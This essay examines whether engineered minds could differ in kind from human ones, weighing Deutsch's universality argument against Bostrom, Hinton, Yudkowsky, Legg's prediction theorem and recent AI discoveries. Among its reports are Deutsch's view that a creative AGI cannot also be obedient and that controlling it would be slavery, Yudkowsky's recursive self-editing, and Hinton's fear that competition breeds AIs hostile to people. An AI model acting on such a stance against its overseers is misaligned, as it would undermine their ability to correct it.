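Bad writing matters little here, because a brilliant mathematician can write badly. The trick that beat the Go program matters more, because a player who understands why surrounded stones are in danger should notice an unusual way of surrounding them. The crows showed a similar weakness when their tube had a second hole. But the Go program only played Go, so its weakness isn't direct evidence about the models that prove theorems.

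Uneven results don't prove that the models lack universality, since a universal explainer could be careless. But the uneven results and the gradual improvement together make it unlikely that machines crossed a single threshold in 2026 and gained the ability to do everything that people can. A critical rationalist can answer that the jump hasn't happened yet and that nothing so far counts as a first step. That answer implies that a machine with no creativity invented the code in the Unique Games proof, which makes it hard to say what Minzer and Moshkovitz used creativity for during their years of work on the same problem.

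## Whether people can understand anything another mind could

Moshkovitz thought the code in the Unique Games proof was alien, but she could ask a model what its noise test achieved and make sense of the reply. A future machine might have an idea that no person could make sense of, however many questions they asked. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch rejects the worry that engineered minds could surpass people as people surpass insects, and he defended this view at greater length in his interview with Patel. His argument goes roughly like this:

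1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can extend both, using the same technology as any rival mind.
4. A being that can create explanations at all can reach any explanation, so no concept is closed to it.
5. No mind can therefore differ in kind from a human one.

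### What a dog's brain could run

In 1985 Deutsch described a universal quantum computer. In a conversation with Steven Pinker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that such a machine could perform any computation that a physical object can perform. A brain is a physical object, so the machine could perform any computation a brain can. The argument also depends on a brain being able to do whatever a computer can. It can, at least slowly, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand.

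Brain hardware doesn't set people apart from other animals, though. The LessWrong author accepts that a dog's brain is a universal computer, and Deutsch told Patel that someone could program an ape with a fully human intellect. Transferring the program from a human mind would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons, but no new brain part. An ape has less memory than a person, but Deutsch thinks this would matter little because people never use all of theirs at once. He can play the piano and drive a car, for example, and was using neither skill while he talked. He also thinks the experiment would be highly immoral, because it would create a person in a deficient brain.

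We can't tell from hardware alone whether people can understand everything with the minds they have now. If hardware settled the question, an ape would differ from a physicist only in degree, and Deutsch rejects that because the ape lacks the right program. An engineered mind might have a program that people lack. Perhaps someone could load that program into a human brain with extra memory attached, but the result might be as unlike an ordinary person as the reprogrammed ape is from an ordinary ape.

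Unlike dogs, people can run a new program without any rewiring, just by following written instructions, such as those for long division.

But following instructions isn't the same as understanding them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer notes written in Chinese. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The same would be true of someone who ran a language model by hand. If the model does a trillion calculations for each word, and the person does one every ten seconds, a single word would take about 317,000 years, and the person might still have no idea why the model produced it.

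The usual reply to Searle is that the man and the rule book together understand Chinese. That may be right, but it doesn't help Deutsch. Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand, and the man still can't read the notes. Deutsch knows that being able to run any program isn't enough. He told Pinker that the main thing a universal machine lacks is knowledge, since somebody has to work out how to program it.

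### More time and more memory

Computer scientists' ideal universal machine has unlimited memory, and no brain does. Deutsch accepts this, and gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Some versions would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion per second would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe to try them all.

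A method published in 1962 saves the best partial routes and reuses them. It needs about a trillion steps, so the same computer could finish in a quarter of an hour if it had enough memory for tens of billions of intermediate results. People invented this method and can teach it in an afternoon. A mind that knew a million such methods might seem to differ from us in kind even though it only knew more. This supports Deutsch.

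Explanations too big to think about as a whole are a harder case for Deutsch. People can keep only about four things in mind at once. If an explanation had 1,000 parts that all affected one another, there would be 499,500 connections. Checking each for ten seconds would take a person about 58 days without sleep, and they might still not understand how the whole works. People usually get round this by grouping parts together, as a chess player sees a castled king rather than five separate pieces. Deutsch's argument assumes that people can break up every explanation in some such way, and nobody knows whether that is true.

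Deutsch could answer that people will be able to enlarge their minds. He told Patel that if somebody were born without the part of the brain needed for love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could send the rest of the brain the same signals that part would have sent. That is a good reason to think living tissue isn't essential. But by the same reasoning, an astronomy device could turn a dog into an astronomer. If such devices count as equipment, dogs differ from people only in degree. If they don't, because they do the thinking themselves, people can't rely on them to catch up with a better mind.

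Patel asked whether all people can understand the same things. He cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level and had trouble with tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thought that, except in cases of serious brain damage, the difference lay in software. His example was Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Someone who wants to learn about quantum computers may likewise have to absorb much of an unfamiliar culture first. That is a reasonable answer, but it shows that the claim that people can understand anything is weak in practice, because someone may be able to understand anything in principle and still never understand most of it.

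### Concepts that might be closed to us

Deutsch told Patel that the British astronomer Martin Rees believes some concepts are beyond us. By Deutsch's account, Rees argues that just as people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, extraterrestrials might understand something that we never could, however much hardware we added to our brains.

The philosopher Colin McGinn developed a similar idea in 1989, calling a mind "cognitively closed" to something if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if people could grasp everything.

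McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. We learn how pain feels by looking inward, but we learn nothing about neurons that way. When we look at a brain, we find cells and chemicals but never the pain, and he argued that any concept we introduce to explain what we see there will also be physical. He thought that some natural property connects the brain to consciousness, but that human minds can't form a concept of it.

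Deutsch replies that anyone who proposes a limit has to explain why it exists. Without an explanation, he told Patel, they could equally well suggest that a robot with a few minutes of prepared remarks had just taken Patel's place. Mathematicians know that some statements are undecidable, but they know this because they have proved it, not because it would be arrogant to expect an answer to everything.

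This is a good reply to Rees, at least as Deutsch reports him, because Rees compares us with apes without explaining what would stop us. McGinn does explain it, but he may underestimate how far people can get by guessing. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain light as a vibration in a mechanical medium, and their successors came to accept fields that need no medium. Nobody could have got that concept just by observation or introspection.

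A chimpanzee that can't understand quantum mechanics can't explain why it can't, so if we had a similar limit, we might not be able to explain it either. Deutsch demands an argument for the claim that people can't reach some explanation, but his own claim that they can reach them all needs one too. Alan Turing gave such an argument for computers by describing a machine that can imitate any other machine, given a description of it. Nobody has done this for explanations. In Naval's 2024 interview *The Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch himself says that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of it.

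He does give a reason for optimism in that interview, which is that people can skip the small steps that natural selection has to take. An engineer can consider an aeroplane with a completely different tail, or even paper wings, and reject a bad design without building it. So people can reach ideas that natural selection can't, but that doesn't mean they can reach every idea.

### Whether a little creativity is possible

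Critical rationalists add that anything that can create some kinds of knowledge can create every kind. One argument for this is that universality is easy to achieve. Deutsch told Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Half a century ago, manufacturers built circuits that could only run washing machines, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that programming one was easier than building a special circuit. If creativity is similar, anything that can create a little knowledge should be only a small step from being able to create any.

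The washing machine example also supports the opposite view. The older circuits came first and did their limited job perfectly well. Manufacturers switched to general-purpose chips because mass-producing one chip for many different products made it cheaper, and natural selection has no equivalent saving when brains evolve. The new chip still only washes clothes, since nobody has given it a program for anything else. Universal software may therefore be hard to produce even if universal hardware is not.

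Deutsch's other argument is that any limit on what a mind can think about will eventually keep it from solving a problem and so stop its progress. In 1900, nobody looking for a way to generate plenty of electricity could have known that the uranium atom would help. A machine built without the ability to think of uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

He allows that such a machine might make small amounts of progress first. But in that case it would create some knowledge and stop, much as the immune system does, and critical rationalists say this is impossible. There may likewise be something people can't think of, as the machine couldn't think of uranium, and we wouldn't necessarily have noticed yet.

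### A limit on every predictor

There is a mathematical limit on what minds can predict. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple program could learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. He considered sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A sequence's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor guesses each symbol from the ones before it, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes for good.

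Every predictor fails on some sequence. We can construct such a sequence by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last symbol, this produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A child could continue that sequence, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

The program for such a sequence is just the predictor's own program plus a short instruction to reverse each guess. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instruction takes 100, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,100, so the predictor can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,100. In general, if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

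K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where K(*p*) is the complexity of the predictor and *c* is a constant, roughly the length of the extra instruction.

A predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side and looks for one that matches the sequence so far. But some programs stall and never produce another symbol, and there is no general way to tell them from slow ones. Legg's predictor therefore has a built-in count of the programs that will keep producing symbols forever. Once that many have produced enough symbols, it can stop waiting for the others.

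Becoming more complex through learning doesn't by itself exempt people from this limit. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and an educated adult has taken in a great deal of information beyond that. But Legg's predictors also learn, and they can store everything they have seen. The theorem still applies to them because they can't learn the number they need by watching the sequence.

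A person could get the number from another source, such as a book, and then follow the same procedure, but the limit would then apply to the person and the book together. An engineered mind would have no advantage, since its makers have no general method for computing that number. Legg also showed that beyond some level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, nobody could prove that a particular predictor had this power.

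The sequences responsible for the limit are also extremely hard to generate. A single short predictor with unlimited time can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Any sequence it can't learn must repeatedly take at least that many steps, and by the 300th symbol, 2ⁿ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real minds don't have unlimited time, though, and Legg says a similar theorem holds for measures of complexity that take time into account.

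More importantly for Deutsch, predicting something isn't the same as understanding it. If a sequence always does the opposite of what someone guesses, that person can still understand why their guesses fail. Deutsch similarly told Patel that if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists couldn't always calculate its value, but they could still write it down and study its properties. So Legg's theorem rules out a universal predictor, human or engineered, but not a universal explainer.

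### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

Another approach is to test whether people can understand what machines have already found. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself to play chess better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

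An earlier version of the paper, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), gives three possible reasons for a machine's superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge people don't yet have. An advantage in computing power is only a difference in degree, so the researchers concentrated on the other two.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They then trained a weaker version of the program on example positions for each pattern, and kept the pattern only if that version did better on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also removed patterns that were already common in human games.

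The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the remaining ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind, and all four improved.

The experiment suggests that even the best human players can learn something from a machine far better than they are. But Schut and colleagues call it preliminary, and with only four players it's hard to rule out that some of the improvement came from practice. A player can also learn to find the right move without knowing why it is right, as the Korean potters did with their kilns. The grandmasters saw only ideas that another program had been able to learn. The discarded patterns might include some that people could never grasp, though many may have meant nothing.

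### Making sense of a mathematical miracle

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a useful case because mathematicians can often say exactly which parts of a discovery they understand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on 20 July 2026. Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to the answer.

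The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. A map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the Jacobian is never zero, every point has a small region around it in which different inputs give different outputs. The conjecture said that different inputs must then give different outputs everywhere, however far apart they are. The map that refutes it has three parts:

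- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with fractions can check those three results in a few minutes, but doing so won't show them why such a map exists.

The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the counterexample a day after its announcement in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He thought it looked like a massive miracle. All 1,329 possible nonconstant terms of the Jacobian vanish, although three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

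By then there was already a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote to rely less on advanced geometry and apparent miracles. It starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) is *t* − 1 times a quadratic, but also *t* − 2 times another quadratic and *t* − 3 times a third. Someone who sees only the cubic therefore can't tell which of these three pairs of factors it came from.

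But suppose we know that the cubic came from multiplying *t* − 1 by the quadratic with roots 2 and 3, and someone changes both factors very slightly. The cubic's roots, which were 1, 2 and 3, move only slightly, so we can still tell that the one near 1 belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible for small changes but not in general, which contradicts the conjecture.

The remaining difficulty is to describe a suitable set of these pairs with three ordinary coordinates. This works if the cubics come from one particular type of slice through the space of all cubics. Tao confirmed this by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He also said he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several of his calculations. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different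 approach, explaining which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

This fits Deutsch's view well. Within days, people understood most of a discovery that had looked inexplicable. The chatbot's help doesn't change that, since a student who learns from a teacher still understands the subject. But the counterexample fits on three lines, and mathematicians could explain most of it with familiar algebra. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test. Even if nobody understands it in ten years, Deutsch could still say that people need longer.

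### From explanations to rights

Deutsch thinks that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can create explanations, would be a person. In the 2019 essay he argues that all thinking beings must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, whatever they are made of, and that they should all have full human rights. He compares making an AGI to raising a child, and says that building one that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life. In another essay, quoted by Gizmodo, he says that treating AGIs like other programs would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". He doesn't extend this protection to existing AI, and says that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but does it no harm.

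Pinker asked Deutsch why a machine would mind being a slave if nobody had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch answered that a creative mind has to be able to change its goals, so it can't also be obedient. Pinker also wondered whether a machine could be generally intelligent with "no one home" to feel anything. Deutsch thought that feelings would come with general intelligence, because human minds are also only computation.

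On this view, animals aren't people, because they don't create explanations. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, a critical essay, quotes Hall going further in a video and saying that only human beings have minds or consciousness. He later said he hadn't meant to limit explanation to humans.

Deutsch's comments to Pinker about computation don't justify leaving animals out. A dog's brain computes too, so he would need a reason why only the computations that create explanations come with feelings, and it isn't obvious that there is one. A baby who touches a hot stove feels pain without having a theory of heat, and an adult in severe pain may be unable to think about anything else, let alone explain the pain. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the important question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk.

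Some animals behave as if they feel pain. In 2000 researchers in Bristol reported that lame chickens ate more feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and that the lamest ate the most. A follower of Deutsch could say that the chickens were only running a program that protects them from injury, and that a robot could do the same without feeling anything. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the ability to create explanations determines whether an animal or a robot feels pain.

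Deutsch may not think that a being must create explanations in order to suffer. He writes that evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs would be the most immoral experiment in history, because it would cause vast suffering along the way. If he means the suffering of the ape-like programs, and not just that of the first people to emerge from them, then he accepts that a being can suffer without creating explanations.

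Different rights may also depend on different abilities. The right to choose one's own career makes sense only for a being that can consider reasons, and Deutsch's test suits that right quite well. A right not to be tortured requires only the ability to suffer, so a dog could have it without ever explaining anything. That right would serve no purpose for a machine that understood quasars but felt nothing.

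## Ways an engineered mind might differ from a human one

Deutsch expects an artificial general intelligence to be a person whose only advantages would be speed, memory and knowledge. People who expect a bigger difference usually point to abilities that a brain lacks, such as copying itself or rewriting its own program. For each ability, we need to know whether it would let a machine reach results that people never could, however much time, memory and equipment they had.

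### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly surpass ours, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it needn't be any better at the work they can do.

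*From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a living one. The simulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. But a cell culture that takes a month to grow would seem to take more than 800 years, so the extra speed would help much more in mathematics than in biology. As with faster nerve signals, this is a difference of degree. Some events, such as explosions, are over before a slow mind can react, but people can record them with a high-speed camera and study them later.

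A collective superintelligence does best at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. It should be compared with a human institution rather than one person. Adding people doesn't always help an institution. One commenter on the guide estimated from lists of important advances that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed bad organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues publish.

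Another commenter, who does experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The early work that won a Nobel Prize required little more than making some graphene and attaching a few wires. Later experiments involved stacking two sheets with an insulator between them and keeping every surface perfectly clean. If poor organisation is slowing research, machines that pooled their results well could progress much faster than equally able people, but if the problems are getting harder, the machines would face the same difficulty. Neither explanation implies that the machines could reach a result that a well-run human institution couldn't eventually reach.

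Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that the kind of mind matters more than the number of minds. Six people have a fair advantage over one, he wrote, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. This is close to what Bostrom means by quality. Deutsch can accept the example, because he thinks chimpanzees have no creativity at all, and a large gap between chimpanzees and humans is not evidence of another between humans and engineered minds.

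It is hard to say what higher quality would consist of. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, defines it as being at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", without explaining what the qualitative difference is. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. Some people with good eyesight can't recognise faces, for example, but many learn to identify their friends by voice, hair or walk. They reach the same result by a slower method, so they differ from other people only in degree. Higher quality would be a difference in kind only if some results couldn't be reached by any slower method.

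Bostrom says that his three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do for itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. This is a weaker claim than Deutsch's, because a mind that builds a better one and leaves the thinking to it hasn't worked out the result itself.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher, thinks digital minds have a great advantage in sharing knowledge. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he describes thousands of identical networks that each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights.

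Suppose three copies start with the same weight at 2. The first copy's data would raise it by 0.3, the second's would raise it by 0.1, and the third's would lower it by 0.1. The average change is an increase of 0.1, so all three copies set the weight to 2.1. They do the same for every other weight, so each copy benefits from examples it never saw.

CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton's estimate that copies of a digital AI with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits at a time. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. According to *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, people communicate at 39 to 60 bits per second. By comparison, a data-centre cable can carry 100 billion bits per second.

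| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send a trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Slower speech | 39 | About 810 years |
| Faster speech | 60 | About 530 years |
| Data-centre cable | 100 billion | 10 seconds |

The table exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Many of the trillion bits make only tiny adjustments, and many repeat what other copies have found. A short sentence can also matter a great deal to a listener who understands it. Telling doctors to wash their hands in chlorinated water before they deliver a baby takes about four seconds, or some 200 bits. Ignaz Semmelweis introduced this rule in a Vienna clinic in 1847, and the death rate among mothers there fell from 11 per cent in 1846 to just over 1 per cent in 1848.

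Brains can't average their connections because no two are wired alike, so a change that helps one would be meaningless in another. Differently built networks have the same problem, but they can learn from each other's answers. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), which Hinton co-wrote, describes two networks that train on separate data while each also learns to match the other's predictions. With this method, extra computers made learning from very large datasets about twice as fast. The method resembles human teaching, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

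Hinton also thinks machines may be better than brains at storing what they learn. In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more than any person. Those figures are a few years old, and they leave out how much language each learns from. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words over 20 years, while large models train on more than 10 trillion. The machine may store more knowledge per connection, but it apparently needs far more examples to do so.

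Training many copies and averaging their changes saves time, but it doesn't let them learn anything that one copy couldn't have learned alone. If the copies start with the same weights and see equal amounts of data, the average of their changes is exactly the change that one network would make after seeing all the data. Hinton compares them to a thousand students who each take a different course and all end up knowing what every course taught. If each course takes 100 hours, one student could take all thousand in about 50 years of full-time study.

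### A built-in sense for code

Yudkowsky proposed giving a machine a built-in sense for code, which humans lack. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter. People looking at a room see chairs and tables because the brain has already sorted the patches of colour into objects, but they have to work out what a computer program does from its individual instructions. In an earlier message, he had called the proposed sense a codic cortex, after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that it would notice simple features of code first and build up to more complex ones.

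*Sensory modality for code*, a response to Yudkowsky's idea, uses robot football to work out what a sense for code would have to do. A camera above the pitch supplies only coloured dots. A vision program groups dots of the same colour into shapes and the shapes into robots, calculates each robot's position, and tracks it from one picture to the next. It discards irrelevant details, such as the robots' texture. A sense for code could likewise replace a group of instructions with a short description of what they do, then combine several descriptions into a larger one.

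The hard part is separating what code does from how it does it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to be removed. One programmer may keep the items in a row of numbered slots, while another stores each item with a note of where to find the next. The two programs look different, but a machine with the right sense would immediately recognise both as stacks.

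People seem to lack a sense of this kind. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and her colleagues scanned programmers' brains while they read code, and found that the programmers relied mainly on a brain network that people use for many kinds of difficult problems. But practice and software can make up for a great deal. Experienced programmers recognise common patterns without studying every line, and software can draw a program as a diagram so that they can use their eyesight to understand it.

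People can understand something they lack the sense to perceive, even if no instrument can replace that sense. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight as a baby and became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, where he lectured on optics. He could explain how light forms a rainbow, though he had no memory of seeing one. Similarly, a machine with a sense for code might find in a second an error that takes a programmer a month to find, but the programmer could still understand it.

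### Reading and rewriting one's own program

People can think about their thoughts, but they can't observe the nerve cells that produce them, watch a memory form, or see what directs their attention. Yudkowsky suggested that an engineered mind could inspect and change such processes. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also lists easy, non-destructive editing among the advantages of digital minds. A machine could copy itself, change the copy, and keep the change only if the copy did better, whereas a person can't test brain surgery on a copy first.

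Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to improve its own program could accelerate progress in a new way. Human culture already grows faster as discoveries accumulate, because each one makes others easier, but the brains making them have stayed much the same. Such a machine would also improve the program that makes its next improvement.

How far a machine could improve itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If every edit makes the machine 10 per cent more capable, 20 edits make it 6.7 times as capable. If the first edit adds 10 per cent and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky himself warned that nobody could infer how fast this would happen from the growth of human culture, and that self-improvement would produce little until the machine was already fairly intelligent.

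An engineered mind with access to its own program would not necessarily understand it. Researchers struggle to interpret a trained network's weights even with full access, and the network has no obvious advantage over them. Giving a network a list of its own weights might help it about as much as a complete map of your brain cells would help you learn French. The network would first have to work out how the weights produce its thoughts, and people can work on that problem too.

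The ability to edit oneself is not a difference in kind, because people already alter their own minds in cruder ways, through education and medicine, and better instruments might let them make finer changes. Repeated self-editing might still produce a mind that differs in kind, if some program can reach explanations that human minds can't. We don't know whether such a program exists, and Deutsch thinks it doesn't.

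### Drives that selection did not set

An engineered mind need not want what natural selection made people want. Yudkowsky joked that if people could edit their own programs, they would enjoy treadmills and feel less bored doing their taxes. Boredom presumably helped keep our ancestors from wasting time on pointless tasks, but it hinders anyone who has to check a million cases.

Boredom and fatigue don't make long, dull work impossible for people. The English schoolmaster William Shanks worked on the digits of pi for some twenty years and published 707 of them in 1873. About seventy years later, D. F. Ferguson found that they were wrong from the 528th place on. A machine that never got bored or tired would have made the calculation more reliably, and could have checked it as often as anyone liked. Few people would do what Shanks did, but people can divide dull work among themselves or give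 it to a calculator.

An engineered mind could have different drives from ours, and these could affect which problems it chooses. A machine with no wish for status might drop a favourite theory as soon as someone refuted it, and one that cared only about prime numbers might never study astronomy. After a century, such a machine could know very different things from us. But its drives wouldn't stop people from learning what it had found if they made the effort.

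Designers probably won't have a free choice of drives, either. In 2023 Hinton suggested that digital minds should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they did not evolve, but he has since become less hopeful. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk in which Hinton traced human tribalism to competition between bands of chimpanzees. He compared this with the race between companies to build the smartest AI, which he expected to produce beings that aren't nice to us. Companies keep the models that do well and drop the others, so a form of selection may shape a machine's drives even without genes.

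### Knowledge with an unusual source

Language models also acquire knowledge in an unusual way, and for this reason the American philosopher L. A. Paul gave them their own category in a taxonomy of knowledge she proposed in 2026. The source of knowledge was already important in her earlier work on transformative experience, where she argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have learned by being told.

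A language model's knowledge comes from a different source than a person's. A person may know that the sea is salty from swallowing seawater or from being told by a parent. A language model has never tasted anything and has no particular witness to rely on. Training adjusted its weights to predict text written by a great many people, and that text includes many mentions of salt water.

The sailor, the child and the model still have the same piece of knowledge in the broad sense. An astronomer who times a laser pulse and a pupil who looks in a book will both find that the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Classifying knowledge by its source can help us decide how far to trust an answer, since a model that learned from text will tend to repeat mistakes that many writers made. But it doesn't tell us what a mind can or can't know unless we find something that only one source can supply.

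The best candidate for a difference is knowing what an experience is like. Saunderson understood optics, but he couldn't have learned from it how red looks. If knowing how red looks is a separate piece of knowledge, a machine that has learned only from text may lack it too. Lichtenberg quotes a broader objection to Hinton's talk from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who replied that researchers are making "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings". Marcus also cited Pope Leo XIV, who had said that true comprehension comes from experience.

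If Marcus and the Pope are right, people have something that the models lack, but that would not give the models any knowledge that people couldn't gain. A model may notice a pattern across millions of documents that no one person has read, but people could read the same documents. Reading 10 trillion words at 250 words a minute would take a person about 76,000 years without sleep. That is far longer than a human life, but the definition of a difference in kind allows for that much time.

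### Machines that inherit human concepts

Current models are a poor guide to how differently a machine could think, because they learn from human writing. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton says that a network extracts its structure from data and will "be like us". He compares training a network to bringing up a child, who imitates the behaviour it sees. He thinks it unwise to use the diaries of serial killers to teach either one to read.

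*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) goes further and argues that the intelligence is in the humans, not the models. One of its examples is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, and a player chooses a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the player the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, and people have discussed the reason at great length. When the researchers invented a new version, the models' answers differed starkly from people's, though the researchers expect them to match again soon.

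The paper also describes what it calls overshadowing, in which a familiar discussion is so dominant that models miss a small change that makes the usual answer absurd. If the doors were made of glass, for example, the player could see the car and wouldn't need advice about probability.

Mistakes like this suggest that a model has inherited an answer without the reasons for it, but they don't show that models trained on human writing can never go beyond it. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture was presumably trained on a great deal of human mathematics, yet it produced a code that Moshkovitz found alien. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton thinks models could improve without much new data by finding contradictions among their own beliefs. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found an error without anyone's help. Popper would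 have recognised this as criticism, although a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false.

AlphaZero is a better test of whether people can understand an unfamiliar mind, because it learned chess without human games, and grandmasters still managed to learn from it. But it was limited to chess, with the same pieces and rules the grandmasters used. A more informative experiment would be to give a machine measurements of the physical world and no human text, then see whether people could understand the concepts it used.

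In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and their colleagues at Columbia University showed a program videos of moving objects, including a double pendulum, which has one arm swinging from the end of another. Physicists need four numbers to describe its motion at any moment: the angle and speed of each arm. The program estimated that about 4.7 were needed. The researchers then examined four variables the program had found. Two seemed to correspond roughly to the angles of the arms, but the researchers couldn't match the other two to anything familiar.

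The two strange variables may just be awkward mixtures of the usual ones, as "north-east" is a mixture of north and east. If so, someone will eventually find how to convert them into the usual ones. If a machine like this made better predictions than physicists did, and nobody found a conversion after decades of work, that would be more troubling for Deutsch than anything a language model has done so far. It still wouldn't prove that people could never understand the machine's concepts.

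### A verdict on each proposal

Even the differences of degree in this table could be large enough to leave people far behind in practice.

| Proposed difference | Kind or degree? | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Degree | A result that depends on thinking quickly, and that recordings and automatic instruments can't bring within a slower mind's reach |
| Many minds working together | Degree | A result that no human institution could reach, however large, well organised and long-lived |
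| Higher quality of thought | Undecided | For kind, an explanation of why a certain result has no slower human route; for degree, a good argument that people can reach every explanation |
| Sharing weights between copies | Degree | Something the copies learn together that one learner couldn't get from the same data |
| Built-in sense for code | Degree | A fact about a program that people couldn't discover or understand with any instrument |
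| Editing one's own program | Degree for the ability itself, undecided for the mind it might produce | An edited mind whose results people can't understand, with an explanation of why they can't |
| Drives that selection did not set | Degree | A discovery that requires a drive people can neither adopt nor do without |
| Knowledge drawn from human text | Degree | Something a model learns from the text that a reader with unlimited time couldn't |
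| Concepts not inherited from people | Undecided | For degree, repeated success in teaching people such concepts; for kind, an explanation of why nobody could learn one of them |
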